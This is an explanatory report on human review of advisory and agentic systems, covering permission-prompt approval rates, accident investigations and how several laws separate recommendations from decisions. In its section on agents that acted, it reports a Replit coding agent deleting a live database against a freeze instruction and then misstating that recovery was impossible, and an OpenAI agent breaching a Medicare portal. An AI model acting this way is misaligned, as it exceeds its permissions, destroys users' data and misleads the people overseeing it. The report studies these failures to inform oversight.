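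### Permission prompts from AI agents

The most detailed figures on agents come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. The post defends the company's decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so Anthropic had a reason to make manual approval look bad.

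The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users still see, so the share of the agent's actions that go ahead without a refusal is even higher. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted before starting work, so they are clearly willing to disagree with the agent. But users can say what they want when they review a plan, whereas a prompt interrupts their work with a question about a single step. They may also reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because the agent made an error.

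An approval rate of 97% is almost no evidence of the miss rate here. It guarantees that users wrongly approved some requests only if they should have refused more than 3% of them, and the real share is presumably much smaller.

Anthropic therefore measured the miss rate directly in a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86.4%, so review reduced the risk by a factor of less than 1.2. This result was worse than in any experiment in the previous section. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

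This supports the suspicion that people check less when errors are rare, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so programmers at work may be more careful. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work. An AI model graded the harm.

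### Interruptions

Users can also let an agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. An Anthropic study from February 2026 measured both habits in Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, reports that this rose to more than 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

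Experienced users thus seem to supervise the work as a whole instead of approving each step. This may work well for mistakes that build up slowly, such as a badly organised program, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in a second. The study does not report what share of errors users missed, because users may interrupt to add information as well as to prevent an error, and nobody counted the errors they failed to interrupt.

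Anthropic interprets the trend as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, reprinted by The Greek Courier). People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to stay for 750 sessions.

### Why the rates differ so much

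| Record | Share of advice followed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, insulin doses | 98.9% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, permission prompts | 97% | Unknown for users, 86% for paid testers |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues, "mandatory" label | 66% | 57% |
| *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* | 63% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, plans | 61% | Unknown |
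| Michalski and Drozdowski, resolution advisories (lenient method) | 54–55% | Unknown |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues, drug interaction alerts | 20% | Unknown |

In the experiments, people often followed wrong advice. Clinicians who override four in five alerts seem to have the opposite problem, but people can learn either habit from how often the advice has been useful.

If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a physician who overrides all of them is right 92% of the time. If one agent request in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who approves all of them is right 99.9% of the time. Checking each request carefully, at 33 seconds apiece, would take the programmer about nine hours to find one dangerous command. People therefore learn to dismiss advice when false alarms are frequent and to accept it when errors are rare. Either way, they get wrong the unusual cases that review is meant to catch.

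*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms make clinicians override alerts out of habit and then overlook the warnings that could prevent harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for a similar decline in attention among people who approve prompts.

Convenience may also matter, although none of these studies tested it. Physicians usually override alerts and programmers usually approve prompts, and in both cases that choice lets them get back to work. A pilot has to disrupt the flight to follow an advisory, while a hotline worker needs a supervisor's approval to ignore a mandatory label.

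Participants in most experiments have little time to get into the habit of trusting a system that rarely errs or ignoring one that constantly gives false alarms. A hospital that relied on a miss rate from such an experiment could therefore underestimate how often its staff would miss a reliable system's mistakes. If the system had constant false alarms, the hospital could worry about staff following bad advice when the bigger problem is that they ignore good advice.

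### Reliance changes after installation

The word "advisory" describes a system's design, but how much people rely on its advice may change while the design stays the same. Within a single session, the paid testers became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command. By contrast, clinicians' acceptance of the gene-based painkiller alerts was steady, at between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024.

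Users can turn an advisory system into one that acts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. On 14 August, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so the agent acted without asking in most cases, although users could switch back.

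A user who clicks "don't ask again" lets the software act without approval, much as a hospital does when it connects a dosing screen to a pump. But probably no engineer hears about the user's change or reclassifies the software.

Credit for human review therefore needs regular checks while the system is in use. If the approval rate rises from 93% to 97%, users may be checking less carefully, or the agent may be making fewer requests that should be refused. An organisation can tell which by periodically repeating the test with planted errors.

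## Accidents caused by advice and accidents caused by action

Records of daily use seldom show which recommendations were wrong, but accident investigators start with a known harm and trace it back to the output that led to it. In three of the cases below, a system advised people, and in two, an AI agent acted by itself. The same four questions apply to each case: who could have stopped the harm, how much time they had, whether they had information that did not come from the system, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

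### Radiotherapy in Panama

Between August 2000 and March 2001, a cancer hospital in Panama gave 28 patients too much radiation, often about twice the prescribed dose. At the government's request, the International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of doctors and physicists. The agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) traces the overdoses to a treatment planning program, not to the radiotherapy machine, which worked properly.

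The program was an advisory system. It calculated how long the beam should stay on, a physicist copied that time from the printout into the patient's chart, and staff then treated the patient for that long.

The hospital placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. The program accepted at most four blocks for each beam direction. When an oncologist wanted five, the physicists at first left the smallest one out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000, they found that the program would accept several blocks if they traced them as a single shape. Depending on how they traced the outlines, the calculated treatment time was either essentially correct or about twice as long as it should have been. The program gave no warning and drew the same diagram as for correctly entered blocks.

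This illustrates Fowler's distinction between a function that stops working and one that works wrongly. While the program refused the fifth block, the staff knew about the problem and found a fairly safe way around it. Once it accepted the blocks and returned a wrong time, they no longer knew there was a problem.

A second physicist checked and signed every chart, but checked only whether the first had copied the numbers correctly, because both assumed that the program's calculations were right. This check could not catch a wrong printout, so it missed this error every time, even though both physicists were trained and did what the hospital expected of them.

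The staff had plenty of time to catch the error, because patients received their radiation in daily doses over several weeks. A physicist who found it after a few sessions could have prevented most of the overdose. The physicists could also have checked independently, by calculating a treatment time by hand or by irradiating a tank of water and measuring the dose, but they did neither when they changed the way they entered the blocks.

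The physicists found the error about four months after patients' symptoms first prompted a review. In November 2000, oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked the physicists to check the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong in the charts because they again assumed the calculated times were correct. More patients fell ill in December. The physicists began searching for a cause in February and found it in March. A measurement in water then confirmed the error.

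Outside auditors also missed it. They visited in February 2001, while the overdoses were continuing, and tested the planning program with a water tank. The measured doses were within 2.1% of the prescribed ones. But the auditors tested beams with no more than one block, and nobody had told them about the new way of entering several blocks. Their result was accurate for the cases they tried, and a test of reviewers with planted errors can mislead in the same way.

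When the IAEA team arrived in May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications. Doctors could not repair most of the damage to the bowel and bladder.

Smaller errors seem to have gone unnoticed too. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* reports acceptable doses for only 11 of 56 patients who had partly blocked beams and whose treatment times came from the program.

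The hospital had two physicists and one assistant for about 1,100 radiotherapy patients a year, and the IAEA warned that a heavy workload can reduce safety. The agency recommended calculating treatment times by hand as a check, testing every new procedure before use, and placing radiation detectors on patients to measure the dose they receive. It also wanted the program to display a warning when someone enters blocks incorrectly. The detectors are the most independent of these safeguards because they would reveal a wrong dose whether the program, the physicist or the machine caused it. But they require equipment and training that some countries find hard to provide.

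### The collision over Überlingen

In Panama, people followed wrong advice, whereas one crew over Überlingen, in southern Germany, did not follow correct advice on the night of 1 July 2002. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner collided, killing everyone on board both aircraft. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing.

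Both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system that gives two crews coordinated instructions. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Boeing's crew received an alert about nearby traffic 50 seconds before the collision and, at 36 seconds, an instruction to descend. The autopilot was off about two seconds later, and the Boeing began to descend as instructed.

The Tupolev's system advised its crew to climb. According to SKYbrary, an air traffic controller instructed the crew at about the same time to avoid the other aircraft, and they followed the controller. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in the appendices to its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). One member of the Tupolev's crew remarked that the system "says 'climb'", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. Eight seconds before the collision,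 the system strengthened its advice to climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, after both had descended from their cruising altitude of 36,000 feet.

The Tupolev's crew had independent information from the controller's instruction, but it led them to reject the correct advice. They also saw the other aircraft, but at night it is hard to judge whether distant lights are higher or lower. With about half a minute left, they had time to obey one of the two instructions but not to find out which was right.

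A clear rule could have settled in advance how pilots should respond to the collision-avoidance system. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU described the system as a last line of defence with only one procedure, which was to follow its advisory. But the international rules were ambiguous, and national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU directed its widest criticism at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service. Skyguide accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

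The accident also exposes a gap in layer of protection analysis, which treats every independent safeguard as reducing risk. Either the controller or the onboard system might have prevented the collision alone. If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev's crew would presumably have climbed as the system advised. If neither aircraft had carried the system, the Tupolev might have descended below a Boeing that stayed level. With both safeguards operating, both aircraft descended. A hospital that adds a human reviewer to an automatic checker should therefore decide in advance which prevails when they disagree.

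### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The city's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren.

US forces selected targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as decision support that identifies priority targets and helps choose weapons. Under US doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike, so Maven is an advisory system.

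The cause of the strike is still in dispute. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, summarises press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. More specific accounts come from anonymous sources:

- Three people told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings included alerts in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
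- An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found three contributing factors: old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. This comes from IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
- Sources quoted earlier in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* put the blame on people.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

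The officials' account and Palantir's denial could both be true. If a database listed the school as part of a naval base, the software could have worked as designed and still recommended the school as a target. Officers could then have relied too much on that recommendation. If the report about the alerts is right, the officers also dismissed a warning that mattered, just as clinicians dismiss most drug alerts.

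The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had been almost finished for months. In May, the head of US Central Command acknowledged that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission rejected the idea that the missiles had been meant for a neighbouring military site, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). This finding is consistent with the press reports if the planners aimed at the building because old data marked it as military. How much Maven contributed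 will be hard to judge until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry.

Analysts and commanders could have stopped the strike. US doctrine provides for target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but the step is optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone began vetting this target, and that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. So independent information seems to have existed that the people making the decision either did not check or did not act on.

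It is less clear how much time they had. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing each target is "exceedingly small". But many people work on targets in parallel, and Central Command had reviewed targets before the war began. Planners could have checked the school weeks earlier, because it was a fixed site.

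### Two agents that acted

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes software from users' descriptions. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies.

The freeze was only an instruction, and no technical barrier stood between the agent and the live data, so Lemkin had no chance to intervene and learned of the deletion afterwards. The agent then told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked. The agent had already done harm by deleting the data, and its advice might have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

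Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Neither measure depends on a user noticing a bad command in time.

In the second case, the victim was not using the agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

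Limits on what OpenAI's agent could reach or the portal's own security could have stopped this breach, but neither did. Officials might then have closed the portal or warned the public, but they did not know about the breach for about three months. A backup, which can restore deleted records, would not have helped because it cannot make leaked records confidential again.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who could have stopped it? | How much time did they have? | Did they have independent information? | Could anyone undo the harm? |
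|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | Physicists and oncologists | Weeks for each patient | Within reach, but they did not calculate or measure until March 2001 | No |
| Überlingen | The Tupolev's crew and the controller | 36 seconds after the advisory | Yes, but the controller's instruction contradicted the correct advice | No |
| Minab | Analysts and commanders | Unclear, possibly weeks | Reportedly yes, but they missed or ignored it | No |
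| Replit | Replit, by setting technical limits beforehand | None once the agent acted | Only after the deletion | Yes, by restoring the database |
| Medicare | OpenAI and the portal's operator | Unclear before the breach | The government had none until September | Not if data leaked, though the reported effects were minor |

In all three advisory cases, people had the authority to reject the system's output before it caused harm. At least 233 people still died, counting only the five deaths in Panama that the IAEA considered probably due to radiation. A person's power to override a system therefore does not by itself rule out severe harm. More time would not necessarily have helped, since the physicists in Panama had far more than the pilots and still missed the error.

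Imagining each system with the opposite design helps show how much the human step mattered. If the planning program in Panama had set the radiotherapy machine directly, the patients would have received the same doses. If autopilots had followed the advisories over Überlingen, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. For Minab, nobody outside the military can tell how much the human step mattered, because officers may have removed other wrong targets from the list before the war.

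The Replit case suggests the opposite. If the agent had needed approval to delete the database, Lemkin would probably have refused, because he had just forbidden all changes. He might still have approved it, since Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused dangerous commands, although Lemkin, unlike them, had his own data to lose. In the Medicare case, an approval step would have helped only if the request had made clear that the agent was about to enter someone else's system.

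These cases don't show whether advising or acting is riskier overall. The advisory cases were much deadlier, but they come from radiotherapy, aviation and war, where errors of any kind can kill. The two agents worked with data. An agent that controlled a radiotherapy machine could do as much harm as the planning program did.

People also make such errors without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed human error. Lawfare cites a 2021 US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians the military had misidentified, and argues that the fault in Minab likewise lies with the Defense Department's practices.

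The cases also don't show how often each kind of system causes accidents. Investigators report the overdoses that patients received, but not those that a physicist caught in time. Suppose that advisory systems caused three disasters in three billion recommendations, and acting systems caused two in 20 million actions. The acting systems would be 100 times as dangerous per use, despite causing fewer disasters. Nobody has comparable counts for the systems described here.

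## How law separates recommendations from decisions

Legislators usually have to decide which systems need strict rules before anyone knows how people will use them. Several laws already regulate recommendations less strictly than decisions. Some base the distinction on the system's formal role, some on how heavily people rely on its output, and some on whether a person can review that output.

### Credit scores and Article 22

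The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, says the word "solely" had long been a concern. Read literally, it would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision.

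The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

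SCHUFA's score is advice in the sense used here, since it has no effect until a lender does something with it. The Court nevertheless held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. It checked three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated credit score.
- Automated processing alone must produce the decision. The Court considered this condition met because SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. It did not examine what the lenders' employees did afterwards.
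- The decision must significantly affect the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

Reliance matters mainly to the third condition. If a lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score has a determining role, and the company that calculated it has made a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about what banks do, not on anything in the score.

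The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. Someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no such information. The bank might owe it, but generally wouldn't have it. Dividing a decision between two companies could therefore leave the applicant without an explanation.

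The ruling has serious consequences for a company in SCHUFA's position because Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German exemption applies. Human intervention will help an applicant only if the person who intervenes relies less on the score than the bank's staff did.

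The Court gave no numerical threshold for "strongly". The physicians who adopted nearly all of an AI system's insulin doses would presumably meet the standard, but the child welfare staff in Pennsylvania might not, because they often dropped "mandatory" cases. A high adoption rate can also mean that the advice was good. That possibility matters less here than in assigning a safety integrity level, because an applicant benefits from an explanation and a chance to object even if the bank was right to trust the score.

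A bigger difficulty is that a company's legal position now depends on how its customers use its product. Suppose SCHUFA sells the same score to two banks. One refuses everyone below 90 points, while the other also reads payslips and often lends to people with low scores. The score would be a decision when the first bank uses it but perhaps not when the second does, and SCHUFA can't tell from its own software which case applies.

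The ruling also leaves some doubt about whether it applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and a bank with its own model has the information about the scoring that SCHUFA's customers lacked. A court may therefore be more willing to treat an employee's sign-off as the decision when one company does both the scoring and the lending, even if the employee checks just as little.

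### Later changes in Europe and Britain

In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

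In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new wording would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. But it would keep the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide how much a human must contribute.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Signing whatever the computer proposes would probably not count as meaningful involvement, although the Act does not specify how much checking is enough.

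The UK also relaxed the rules for decisions classified as solely automated. Companies may generally make such decisions as long as they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Parliament made the classification harder to evade but less burdensome, which reduces the incentive to hire people just to sign off on automated decisions.

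### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include the stand-alone uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, exam grading and credit scoring. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must have at least one of four purposes:

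- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grades, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

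The exemption for preparatory tasks is in tension with the SCHUFA ruling, in which the Court refused to treat a credit score as merely preparatory. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as credit scoring does. A credit score for individuals is therefore high-risk however often banks follow it.

The provider uses a system's intended purpose to judge whether it will "materially influence" decisions, although the phrase sounds like a measure of how much people rely on the system. The provider documents this assessment before putting the system on the market. Suppose a provider sells a tool to summarise the documents in applications for public benefits, and treats this as preparation. If caseworkers later read only the summaries, the tool would have considerably more influence with the same stated purpose, and a missing sentence could lead them to deny someone a benefit.

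The exemption also applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. AI in a medical device or a machine is high-risk under a separate rule if the product needs an outside safety assessment, and that rule has no exception for systems that only advise. Hospital dosing software could therefore be high-risk whether it recommends a dose for a nurse to enter or sets the pump itself.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the legislators mention particularly for systems that give recommendations. On this point the Act treats advice as a special source of risk, nearly the opposite of the engineers' traditional view.

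But awareness may not help much, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 requires conditions that let a person catch mistakes, but it does not limit how many mistakes may get through.

When an AI system identifies someone from biometric data, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This helps much less if the same image misleads both of them.

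Companies do not have to comply with these requirements yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities. The EU postponed the Annex III rules mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. It will be some time before anyone can tell whether Article 14 improves human review.

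### Decision support in American medicine

American law draws a more detailed line for medical software. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The exemption can save developers a lot of work, because the FDA can require manufacturers to obtain clearance or approval before selling a device.

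Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the agency's current interpretation, dated 29 January 2026. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
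4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion depends on the kind of data the software analyzes, not on whether the software advises or acts. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a continuous stream of sensor readings counts as a pattern. Software that recommends insulin doses from continuous readings is therefore a device, even if a nurse could easily check the dose.

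The fourth criterion comes closest to the engineers' idea of an effective safeguard. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and how well it performed. It also recommends that the software show relevant patient information and flag missing or corrupted data. A nurse who sees only "three units" has nothing to review, but can look for a mistake if the screen also shows the glucose readings, the patient's weight and the rule that produced the dose.

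Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional probably won't have time for a review. The FDA also notes that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from the requirements for devices. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device. The agency draws the same distinction between care recommendations for chronic back pain and for back pain after an accident. The US military's standard is similarly strict about displays that require an immediate response.

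The exemption also depends on who receives the recommendations. Software that gives them to patients or their caregivers is a device, even if software that gives the same advice to professionals could be exempt. This makes sense if the exemption is based on the recipient's ability to find errors, since most patients can't judge a recommended treatment as a physician can.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

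In the previous version of its guidance, issued in September 2022, the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the FDA has now moved this limit to the fourth criterion but kept its overall approach to urgent decisions. Covington adds that the agency still has not explained when a decision is "time critical". National Law Review warns that the term could cover many situations in health care.

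The larger change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the new reading of the third criterion as more relaxed on this point. The FDA still considers a specific output or directive to fail the criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce its device requirements. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

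The old preference for lists was based on the assumption that physicians exercise more judgement when they have to choose among several options. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, since radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when they saw five ranked diagnoses than when they saw one. That is only one experiment, but it gives little reason to think that the FDA weakened review by tolerating single recommendations.

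The agency made these changes quickly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that it issued a first revision on 6 January without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The 29 January version replaced that revision. Neither version is binding, so a developer may show in another way that professionals can review its recommendations.

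The developer does not normally have to show that physicians review the explanations. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to determine whether their software meets the fourth criterion, but otherwise the exemption depends on what the software is meant to make possible. Physicians at a hospital could ignore every explanation, however good, without the software becoming a medical device.

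### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has tried to define what a human reviewer must do. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover significant decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. A business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision. In many cases it must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

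The regulations apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who clicks "approve" without opening the file fails the second requirement, even if they have the authority to refuse.

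An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which is close to the European idea of drawing strongly on a score. The regulator dropped this part in 2025, after businesses objected to the cost.

The difference would matter for a loan officer who understands the credit score, reads the whole file and has the authority to lend, but still refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores. California would treat those decisions as made by a human, while under the SCHUFA ruling the company that calculated the score probably made them too. California's approach is better at recognising a careful reviewer who usually agrees with the computer, but it requires evidence of what happened during the review, which is harder to collect than a count of refusals.

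### Liability for what a model does

Federal legislators have taken a different approach in the draft SAFE AI Act, which covers the most advanced AI models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026. They promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

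According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision seems to fit the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, whose operator was not using the agent.

The legal outcome is less clear if a model recommends ten units of insulin instead of one and a nurse enters that dose. The patient is a third party, but the nurse performed the action that did the harm. A court might decide that a recommendation is also an action, or it might leave the patient to sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law. If recommendations don't count as actions, a developer could reduce its liability by requiring a user's approval before every risky tool call.

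Liability has an advantage over classification because nobody has to predict before release how much people will rely on a system. A court looks at one event after it has happened and can find out what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and whether they could realistically have refused. But compensation comes after the harm, and some victims won't learn what caused it for months, as in Panama, or at all.

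Congress has not passed the draft, and Hashim and colleagues write that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that a separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

### How the tests treat a token reviewer

The rules differ in whether adding a person who approves everything would change a system's legal position.

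| Rule | What matters | Type of test | Would a token reviewer change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Whether the recipient draws strongly on the output | Actual reliance | Probably not |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Mixed | Not if courts read "meaningful" strictly |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system's intended task and influence | Mostly formal role | Not by itself |
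| FDA guidance | Whether a professional can review the basis | Ability to review | Possibly, if a real review was feasible |
| California regulations | Whether a competent person with authority analyses the output | Ability and actual review | No, if the regulator can prove it |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Whether the model took an unintended action | Formal role | Possibly |

The tests based on reliance and actual review are the hardest to evade, but they require the most evidence. A supervisory authority can ask a bank how many people with low scores received loans, but it will have more trouble establishing whether an employee thought about each application or just opened the file for 20 seconds.

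### The case for a formal line

The best argument for regulating a system by its formal role is that this gives developers certainty. A developer can tell before release whether its software sends a command to a pump or displays a number, but not how nurses will treat that number three years later. If the rules depended on how much nurses relied on the number, the same software could be exempt in one ward and regulated in the next, and its category could change with staff turnover.

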